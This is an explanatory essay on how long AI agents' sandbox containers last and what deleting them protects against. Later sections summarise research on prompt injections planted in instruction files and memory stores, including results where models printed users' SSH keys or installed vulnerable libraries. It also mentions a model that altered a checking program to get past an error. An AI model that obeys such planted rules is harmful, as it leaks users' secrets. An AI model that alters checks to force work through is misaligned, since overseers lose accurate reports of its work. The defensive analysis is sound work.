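An idle timeout works differently, because a model that keeps using its container never reaches it. The timeout matters when the model or the user stops using the container for a while and then needs it again.

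A container can expire during a research task even while the user is still there. A model might load a table of sales figures, spend 25 minutes reading web pages about the market, and then try to draw a chart. The table may be gone because the model didn't use the container while it was reading. A long calculation in the background raises a similar problem if the provider doesn't count a running program as use.

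Human review causes the longest gaps. If a model finishes a draft analysis at 17:00 and its user reads it the next morning, the container will have been idle for some 15 hours. A plausible increase in the idle limit, from 20 minutes to an hour or two, would not cover that. METR's horizons are of little use for judging such cases because its tasks are self-contained, well specified and can be scored by computer, so the agent doesn't need to wait for a colleague's answer.

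A short idle timeout does little harm if the provider saves the workspace first. Willison (2026) reports in *Fly's new Sprites.dev addresses both developer sandboxes and API sandboxes* that in January 2026, Fly.io's Sprites went to sleep after 30 seconds without activity. That is a fortieth of OpenAI's limit, but a user who returned the next morning would still find the files there. Fly.io says a Sprite now also keeps its memory during sleep, though not its network connections.

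On OpenAI's service, expiry could also stop a stored conversation from continuing, and a new container didn't always help. In the forum thread *"Container is expired" error in OpenAI Responses API Stream*, a developer created a replacement container, but the API rejected it because its ID didn't match the old one. The developer concluded that "there is no recovery here" for anyone who lets OpenAI manage the conversation.

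Another developer got around the problem by retrieving the stored conversation, deleting the item that recorded the old code run, and sending the message again. This also removed that code from the model's context. Before this workaround, expiry had blocked even follow-up questions that didn't need the container. A longer-lived container would have avoided the failure, but so would software that handled expiry properly.

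### Runs that broke in the middle

The most direct complaint about a long task comes from the thread *Container Expiring (last_active_at < 60 sec) during o3 Deep Research Background Mode*. Deep research is a mode in which a model searches the web at length and writes a report. The developer had uploaded a CSV file and wanted a long report with charts. In runs longer than about 30 minutes, the container usually expired before the report was complete.

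The idle timeout doesn't explain this. The container's record showed activity within the last 30 seconds, and the developer was already requesting its details to keep it alive. A second user reported losing a container within three minutes of starting.

Someone replying in the thread thought this was a bug, since a container that the model keeps using shouldn't expire. They suggested sending the container small file uploads during the run, but admitted that this workaround was difficult. In a later reply, someone asked for the IDs of recent failed requests so the problem could be investigated, but no cause appears in the thread.

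If these accounts are accurate, the first developer's runs probably meet the test for a binding limit, because the model was still working when it lost the container. But the accounts are anecdotes, and nobody in the thread repeated a failed run in a container that stayed open, so a different fault could have ended the job anyway. The service also seems to have broken its own rule, so the accounts are weak evidence on whether 20 minutes of idle time is too short.

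### The cost of rebuilding

When a model can save its files, an absolute lifetime splits a long job into several shorter ones, each with its own setup. The Elixir user in *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache* needed about 13 minutes to prepare a machine. Suppose a project with the same setup time needs 480 minutes of work, and each container lasts 60 minutes, including setup.

Each container then provides 47 minutes of useful work. Ten of them provide 470 minutes, so the job needs an eleventh for the last ten minutes. Setup takes 11 × 13 = 143 minutes, compared with 13 minutes in one lasting container. The whole job takes 623 minutes instead of 493, or about 26% longer.

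In general, if the work takes *W* minutes, setup takes *s* and a container lasts *L*, the job needs *W* / (*L* − *s*) containers, rounded up. The cost grows slowly at first and then very fast as the lifetime approaches the setup time:

| Container lifetime | Containers needed | Total setup | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 240 | 3,120 minutes | 60 hours |
| 30 minutes | 29 | 377 minutes | 14.3 hours |
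| 60 minutes | 11 | 143 minutes | 10.4 hours |
| 8 hours | 2 | 26 minutes | 8.4 hours |
| 24 hours | 1 | 13 minutes | 8.2 hours |

If the lifetime were 13 minutes or less, no work would begin. Lengthening it from 15 minutes to an hour saves almost 50 hours, but lengthening it from eight hours to 24 saves only 13 minutes. A faster setup also saves time. With the four-minute setup from the refund example, one-hour containers would add only 32 minutes to the job.

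These figures are illustrative. They assume that the model saves all its files before each container expires, that it can divide the work at any point, and that it needs no time to work out where it left off. If it lost ten minutes of unsaved work at every expiry, the job would need 13 one-hour containers and take almost 13 hours. And any step that runs for more than 47 minutes without saving would never finish.

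The 480 minutes are also running time. A model that works three times as fast as a person would do 24 hours of human work in that time, about 14 times Opus 4's horizon. So when Anthropic's containers lasted an hour, a model was very unlikely to finish such a job even in a container that never expired. For a model that works at human speed, the job is an eight-hour task, and Opus 4.6 was the first model in the earlier table with a 50% horizon that long. By then, Anthropic's containers lasted 30 days.

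### Fly.io's case against disposable sandboxes

Fly.io argues that rebuilding a workspace is wasteful whether or not it stops the model. In *Code And Let Live*, published when the company launched Sprites, Kurt Mackey (2026) calls ephemeral sandboxes "obsolete" and says agents should have ordinary computers, meaning machines that have durable storage and don't disappear after one job. An agent with such a machine can finish one pull request and start the next without reinstalling the project's packages.

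Mackey also objects that disposable containers make extra work for developers, who set up databases and file stores outside the sandbox because they can't trust a file to stay where the agent wrote it. He similarly objects to plan files, which he says are often just badly encoded lists of data that the agent could have kept on a disk.

Although he argues against time limits, he concedes that most agent tasks are short and are often limited only by how fast the model produces text. He guesses that 99% of sandbox runs probably need less than 15 minutes, but he gives no data for this.

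His exceptions are jobs in which a program or a network takes up most of the time. To write the documentation for Sprites, for example, he had Claude build and test examples for the company's API one at a time. He says that for some APIs, the waiting alone would exceed a sandbox's time limit. This is plausible, because a faster model doesn't make another company's server respond sooner. But the argument rests on one developer's experience, and he doesn't report a job that failed in a disposable container and then succeeded on a Sprite.

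Another of Mackey's examples is more a running service than a long task. He used Claude to build a program that manages his children's devices, and has kept it running on a Sprite for a month. Deleting the Sprite would shut down a program he uses every day, even though Claude finished building it long ago.

Fly.io sells the alternative it recommends, and Mackey acknowledges, "Obviously, I'm trying to sell you something here." The delays from rebuilding are real, as the Elixir user's 13 minutes show, but Mackey's commercial interest makes his choice of examples a less reliable guide to how often those delays matter. In its later comparison, Fly.io points out that much of the industry now offers persistent files. That is evidence of demand, though the demand may exist simply because customers dislike waiting.

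Starting each task on a clean machine also has practical benefits. A workspace that lasts for months collects old packages, edited settings and half-finished files. Code can depend on one of them without anyone noticing, then fail on any machine that lacks it. If an agent's tests pass on a fresh machine, the repository and setup script contain everything the tests need. Separate containers also let several agents work at once without changing one another's files, as in Carlini's compiler project.

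Mackey compares developers who defend fresh environments to hostages who sympathise with their captors, and asks whether anyone sets up a new computer to start a new branch. People generally don't, but they usually remember what they installed last week, while a model in a new session has only its notes.

Willison, who discloses that Fly.io sponsors some of his work, likes Sprites partly because they can also provide a clean start. A developer can save a checkpoint of a clean machine, run some code, and then return to the checkpoint. In April, the technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) wrote that Sprites give up the simplicity of throwaway containers in exchange for better recovery, including of system changes that Git doesn't track. It advised teams to consider both kinds of workspace according to their needs.

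### What stopped models first?

Even when a container expired too soon, a longer lifetime would have helped only if no other limit was about to stop the model. In 2023, programs in ChatGPT often reached the execution timeout of one or two minutes first. The model could often split a calculation into shorter runs, so the timeout restricted the kind of program it could run more than the total length of its work.

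The context window was the next limit on larger projects, as Anthropic found with Opus 4.5. A 30-day container could outlast more than 250 sessions of the average length in Carlini's project, so a developer has to handle a full context window long before the container expires.

A model's unreliability is harder to work around than container expiry. METR's agents work in a task environment until they finish or reach a limit on tokens or time, and METR checks whether they had enough tokens. Its time horizons therefore give a rough idea of what a model can do when its workspace lasts. If Opus 4 fails half of all 101-minute tasks under those conditions, expiry isn't the reason, and a longer container lifetime won't prevent most of those failures.

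A 50% success rate is also a low standard. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it doesn't measure reliable performance, and that the newest models would still fail many of METR's tasks if the standard were 80% or 95%. Benchmark tasks may be easier than ordinary work, too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own research in 2026. He found that models reached 80% success only on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusted it for unclear tasks and faulty tools.

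These figures aren't directly comparable with METR's, partly because an expert on a project can do a task much faster than the outsiders METR hires. Still, a nine-minute task would fit within the lifetime of any container discussed here.

Longer assignments pose the same difficulty. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. More time in a container might let a model recheck its work, but would not by itself improve its judgement.

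Money can also run out first. Most of it goes on the model, so a user who can afford the model can nearly always afford to keep its container. At Anthropic's price of $0.05 an hour, 16 containers running for two weeks would cost about $269. Carlini's project cost just under $20,000 over that time, so container rental at that price would have been a little over 1% of the bill.

METR has tried to measure when further spending on an agent stops being worthwhile. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had already made 82 improvements. Each run could spend up to $10,000. METR estimated the budget at which a person would achieve the same improvement for the same money. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress,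 while Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of about 1.5%.

On this one task, paying a person became a better use of money well before the agents' budget ran out, though METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

### Chat users, developers and coding agents

For people using ChatGPT in 2023, expiry mostly limited how long they could stay away from a session. GPT-4 was unlikely to complete a task long enough to fill a session, and after a break it could usually rerun its old code if the user still had the input file. Expiry contributed indirectly to the limit for the traveller who reached the message cap after repeated uploads. The evidence is almost entirely forum posts, which show that sessions expired but not how often that ended a task.

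Developers have the stronger case that expiry limited their models. The one-hour rule of 2025 could stop continuous work, the deep-research runs failed before producing a report, and an expired container could block a whole conversation. A developer who knew about the problem could often avoid it by saving files, polling, or changing a setting. Few tasks were probably affected, because Opus 4 rarely succeeded at work that took more than an hour to run. This is an inference from METR's time horizons and its rough statement about speed. Anthropic has not published success rates for the same tasks under the one-hour and 30-day rules.

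When a workspace expires, a coding agent mainly loses the time it takes to rebuild it. Repositories and cached environments keep that time short for most projects, but an agent can still lose hours over a long job if the project is slow to set up and has no working cache. The experiments by Qin and colleagues don't show how often losing a workspace makes a task fail, because their agents never lost one partway through a problem.

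No published experiment appears to have varied a container's lifetime while keeping the model, the task and the budget the same. Such an experiment could run one model on tasks that take it several hours, in containers that last one hour, eight hours and a week, with and without instructions to save its work. Suitable tasks are scarce. In January 2026, only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and a model working at four times human speed would finish an eight-hour task in two hours.

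## What does wiping a workspace protect against?

Expiry seldom stopped a model from finishing its work, but it made users lose time and files. Deletion may still be justified if it protects them from something worse.

Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses one container for the refund investigation described earlier and then for another client's accounts. After the first job, the container might still hold the 400 customer orders, a checking program that the model altered to get past an error, and a saved web page with instructions aimed at AI models. During the second job, the model could mix up the two clients' data, rely on the altered program or follow the web page's instructions. Deleting the container between jobs removes all three. The next job starts from the provider's standard disk image, so anything odd in the container must have come from that job or its inputs.

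Wiping a container protects only against what is stored nowhere else. If the firm has also saved the orders, the program or the web page outside the container, the next container may receive them again.

### What providers claim for deletion

OpenAI promises to delete hosted shell data at expiry, which helps protect against private data being left behind. For Codex, OpenAI says it removes secrets "for security reasons" before the agent starts, but it discusses cached containers only in terms of speed and compatibility with the user's code.

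Anthropic gives each Claude Code cloud session a fresh virtual machine but credits other measures with keeping it secure. Web traffic leaves the machine through a proxy that filters content and limits the rate of requests. A second proxy keeps the user's GitHub password or token off the machine. Git uses a limited credential inside the machine, which the proxy checks and swaps for the real one. This protects the token during the session, which deleting the machine afterward can't do. Users who put their own token in the environment's settings lose that protection, because any command Claude runs can then read it.

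Wiping a container removes altered programs and planted instructions, but neither company's documentation for these coding environments presents it as a defence against them. The companies may consider the benefit too obvious to mention.

### One container for every custom GPT

In early 2024 Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind Embrace The Red, showed that ChatGPT's short-lived containers could expose a user's files. The problem involved custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and reference files and can publish for others.

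Rehberger needed no special tools for the test. He uploaded a file in an ordinary ChatGPT chat and asked the model to list the contents of `/mnt/data` and give the container's hostname, the name that identifies a machine. He then opened a chat with a custom GPT that had Code Interpreter turned on and made the same requests. The hostname was the same, and the custom GPT could read and overwrite the uploaded file.

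ChatGPT used one container per user, shared by all of that user's GPTs. A GPT could not reach other users' files, but a malicious creator could have written instructions telling the model to look for files from the user's other chats. Rehberger's example was a CSV file of personal finances. A malicious GPT could also have overwritten such a file, causing another chat to analyse false figures.

Private GPTs were exposed too. As soon as one ran code, ChatGPT copied that GPT's reference files into the shared container, where any other GPT the same person used could read them. Rehberger advised people who had built private GPTs with confidential files to turn off Code Interpreter.

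Rehberger had reported the problem to OpenAI in November 2023. OpenAI confirmed that it was a security issue but did not answer his later questions, so he published after more than 90 days, as is usual among security researchers. By then, the only change he had noticed was that new GPTs had Code Interpreter turned off by default. OpenAI fixed the problem in May 2024. Rehberger had recommended a separate container for every GPT session and noted that Google's Bard already seemed to keep its chats separate.

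These containers were ephemeral, but that did little to protect the files. Suppose a container expired after 20 minutes without use, and a user uploaded bank records at 10:00 and opened a malicious GPT at 10:10. The records would still be in the container, and the new chat's activity would probably delay its expiry. If each chat had had its own container, the records would have been safe from the GPT even if both containers had lasted a month.

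A shorter workspace life reduces how long chats can read one another's files. But users couldn't rely on this because they could neither predict nor force a reset. The command `%reset -f` had seemed to work for a while but no longer did, so the best users could do was ask the model to delete the files.

### Instructions that come back

A prompt injection is text that an attacker writes hoping a model will treat it as an instruction. An injection on a web page normally affects only the session that reads the page. If it gets into a file or memory that later sessions load, it can affect those sessions too.

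*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks of this kind, describes the process with two equations. After session *t*, the memory system updates its contents:

*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ)

Here *τ*ₜ is the record of the session, including whatever the model's tools returned, and *U* is the process that turns this record into memories. Before each session, the system retrieves the memories that seem relevant to the new task *x*ₜ and gives them to the model as *c*ₜ:

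*c*ₜ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

If a tool returns a poisoned web page in session 1, the page becomes part of *τ*₁. The system may then store the attacker's text in *M*₁ and retrieve it in session 2. The container appears in neither equation, so deleting it after session 1 leaves *M*₁ unchanged. Emptying the memory would remove the attacker's text along with everything useful.

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when their files already contain a malicious instruction. They built a working directory for a fictional software engineer, with instruction files, notes and a small code library. They then planted a malicious rule in one of the files and gave the agent an ordinary task. They tested Claude Code and Codex, each with two models, and ran every condition ten times.

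One rule, in `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, required every new Python file to include code that printed the user's private SSH key, which works like a password for logging in to other machines. The rule described this as licence auditing. Another, in a file of software preferences, required the agent to install a version of the PyYAML library with known security flaws. A third required it to recommend an Amex credit card in any answer about finance.

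In single sessions, Haiku 4.5 added the key-printing code in eight of ten trials and GPT-5.2 in three. The two stronger models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, never added it, but Opus installed the flawed library in nine trials and GPT-5.5 in eight. A model that refuses an obvious theft may therefore still follow a rule that looks like routine setup. GPT-5.5 also recommended the credit card in every trial, while Opus never did.

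Gadgil and colleagues then tested whether the rules lasted. The agent did one coding task, an unrelated harmless task and a second coding task, all in the same workspace. These are the results for the SSH key:

| Model | Printed the key in the first coding task | Printed the key in the second coding task | Rule still in the files at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
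| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Gadgil and colleagues attribute Haiku's increase to its own earlier work. The first task had left the key-printing code in `astar.py`, and the model was less suspicious of code already in the project. A fresh container would probably have prevented that increase, unless someone had committed `astar.py`. If the planted rule was in the repository, the model would still have faced it, with roughly the same risk as in the first task.

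Haiku's results for the flawed library fell instead, from 80% to 10%, but only because the library was already installed by the second task. In a fresh container, Haiku would probably have installed it again.

Wiping can also undo a repair. GPT-5.2 deleted the SSH rule in all ten trials and GPT-5.5 in eight, and both added rules against exposing secrets. In a hosted workspace, unless the agent pushed those edits and someone merged them, they would disappear with the container and the next session would start with the malicious rule again.

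Opus was more cautious about editing the files. When it found the credit card rule, it ignored the rule, pointed out the suspicious lines and asked whether to delete them. That seems reasonable, since a user might have written an odd rule on purpose. But if the user doesn't reply, the rule stays for the next session, which might use a less careful model.

The agents in this experiment ran on local files, but the result matters for hosted services too. Anthropic says that every clone in a cloud session includes the repository's `CLAUDE.md`, hooks and skills. A planted hook could be worse than a planted rule, because Claude Code runs hooks automatically and an attacker wouldn't have to fool the model.

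However, Claude can push only to the session's current branch, so its changes to these files don't reach sessions that start from the main branch until someone merges them. Carefully reviewing changes to instruction files and hooks therefore protects later sessions better than deleting the container does.

### How the instructions get in

An attacker still has to get the text into a saved file. Gadgil and colleagues found it difficult to make agents overwrite their own instruction files with outside content. They suggest an attacker could more easily rely on users copying an instruction file from a public repository without reading all of it.

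Automatic memory may be much easier to poison. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents, web pages and repositories to make assistants store false memories about their users. These memories could lie dormant and affect several later conversations. GPT-5.5 stored them in up to 99.8% of attempts and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95%.

Those figures cover only storing the memory. It can do harm only if the assistant also retrieves it in a later conversation and acts on it. The results may differ from what Gadgil and colleagues found because these assistants are meant to save facts about their users, whereas an agent has less reason to rewrite a project's rules in response to something it read on a web page.

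In the attack described in *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), the attacker can only publish material that the agent might read, and can't see the agent's replies or reach the user's computer. The agent saves instructions hidden in that material, and a later task triggers them, causing the agent to disclose private information. The paper's targets include agents such as Claude Code.

Developers can't make memory less active without losing some of its benefits. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that saving and retrieving memories aggressively improves agents' performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. It also finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover attacks through memory.

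### When the starting point is already compromised

Deletion works better against changes that exist only on the machine. Gadgil and colleagues describe a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious npm package altered Claude Code's memory files and one of its hooks. The changes affected every project on the computer and survived a reboot. Anthropic has since blocked that method. Similar changes to a cloud machine that Anthropic discards after the session would normally disappear with the machine.

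The altered files might come back after a wipe if the setup script had installed the package, because the environment cache would then copy them into each new session. Rebuilding the cache wouldn't help while the script still installed the same package. Wiping a workspace returns it to a known starting point, which is useful only if someone has checked that the starting point is clean.

When colleagues share a cache, as on Codex's business and enterprise plans, the problem affects all of them. Private data from one person's task shouldn't get into the cache, because the cache is created before the agent starts work. But if the setup script writes a password into a settings file, the cache could include that file even though Codex removes the original secret. The script would be safer if it deleted such files before finishing.

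Anthropic lets administrators share a Claude Code environment with everyone in an organisation. It warns them not to put passwords in the environment, because anyone who uses it can read its variables. Anthropic doesn't say whether members also share the saved disk image.

The table shows what deleting one container would achieve in these cases, and what else someone would have to do:

| Problem | Does deleting the container remove it? | What else is needed |
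|---|---|---|
| Customer's data copied into the container | Yes, but only that copy | Delete the upload and any other copies |
| Program altered during the session | Yes, unless someone committed it | Check the repository |
| Malicious rule in the repository's `CLAUDE.md` | No | Remove it from every branch in use |
| False entry in a memory store | No | Find and delete the entry |
| Malicious package installed by the setup script | No | Correct the script, then rebuild the cache |
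| SSH key that an attacker has already copied | No | Replace the key |

### Drexler's bounded services

A broader argument for giving AI systems short, limited jobs predates these products. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that very capable AI could be a collection of services, each of which completes a limited task with limited resources in a limited time, rather than a lasting agent with goals of its own.

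Drexler was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim of instrumental convergence, which is that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with almost anything. Drexler accepts this for goals that concern the long-term future. But a system whose whole task is to translate one sentence gains nothing from surviving until next week. Planning for that would waste resources, so Drexler expects developers' pressure for efficiency to suppress it. He argues that this would hold however intelligent the system was.

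Digital systems can store memory separately, so a developer can have a system carry out a task without letting it learn anything for the next one. Drexler adds that if fixed, memory-free copies handle each problem, each copy decides without knowing the earlier decisions. This would make it harder for several systems to cooperate in deceiving people.

Deleting a container provides this kind of limit only if nothing important gets out of it. In Carlini's compiler project, every session began in a fresh container, but the work continued for two weeks through a shared repository. Drexler writes that a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, but each of Carlini's agents had a great deal of information to pass on.

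Keeping files doesn't turn a model into the kind of agent that worried Bostrom, either. The compiler project had a definite product, and an agent could keep its workspace for the whole two weeks without acquiring any goal beyond finishing that product. An agent told to make as much money as possible would have an open-ended task even if its containers lasted five minutes, as long as it could leave itself notes. Drexler considers money-maximising agents a particularly difficult problem. He also warns that connected services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and shared notes are one way to connect them.

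Drexler has since written, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, that his model fitted the development of AI "quite well", although language models were far from anything he had expected. In a November 2025 newsletter, *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, he described systems that start dozens of models on demand for "ephemeral tasks", with "no persistent, unified entity" behind them.

That fairly describes a hosted agent whose provider replaces its container after every session. But a planted rule can last without a persistent entity if it is in a file that the next model will read. To come closer to Drexler's limits, a developer would have to restrict what each session can read and save for later, and how much it can spend.

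### Thirty days and zero retention

Some organisations require zero data retention, which means the provider must not keep their data after returning a response. A container that the provider can restore for 30 days conflicts with this requirement, because the provider has to keep its contents to restore it.

Anthropic says it keeps all data processed in the container, including uploads and outputs, for up to 30 days. It directs customers to a separate list of features that qualify for zero retention. That list is relevant even to customers who never requested a container, because the current web search tool can start one automatically.

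The end of the 30 days doesn't clear Anthropic's separate file store, either. If a client asked the bookkeeping firm to erase its records, the firm would have to consider the container, the file store, the conversation, the repository and any memory store. OpenAI's containers hold data for less time, but its file store raises the same problem.

### What investigators lose

Wiping a container may destroy the best evidence of what an agent did. If a company discovers that one of its agents printed an SSH key, investigators will want to see the altered Python file, the packages installed at the time and any programs still running. If the provider has already wiped the container, they have to work from records stored elsewhere.

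Anthropic keeps a transcript of each Claude Code cloud session, and by default Claude adds the transcript's web address to the commits and pull requests it creates. A reviewer who finds a suspicious change can therefore open the session that produced it. The security proxy also records the names of the websites the machine tried to reach.

These records have gaps. A website's name doesn't show what the agent sent there. The transcript might show the command that started a background program but not what the program did afterwards. The model's own account isn't a reliable substitute. Gadgil and colleagues caution that its explanation for an action may be a justification made up afterwards. A copy of the disk would help fill these gaps, and a copy of the memory could show what was still running.

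In several incidents in 2026, agents also left data or software on outside systems. Deleting the agents' containers would not have removed it, and the containers could have helped investigators find it.

A saved checkpoint can also speed up recovery. If an agent installs a harmful package at 14:00, the user can return to a checkpoint from 13:00 and keep the morning's work, which a fresh container would lose unless someone had saved it elsewhere. But the user has to know when the problem began. If a false memory lies dormant for weeks, every recent checkpoint might date from after the attack, and restoring an old disk wouldn't correct a memory store outside the container.

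After a suspected attack, it therefore makes sense to disconnect the container from the network, save a copy for investigators and continue the work in a clean one. The copy may contain customers' data and working passwords, so the company has to restrict who can open it and decide when to delete it.
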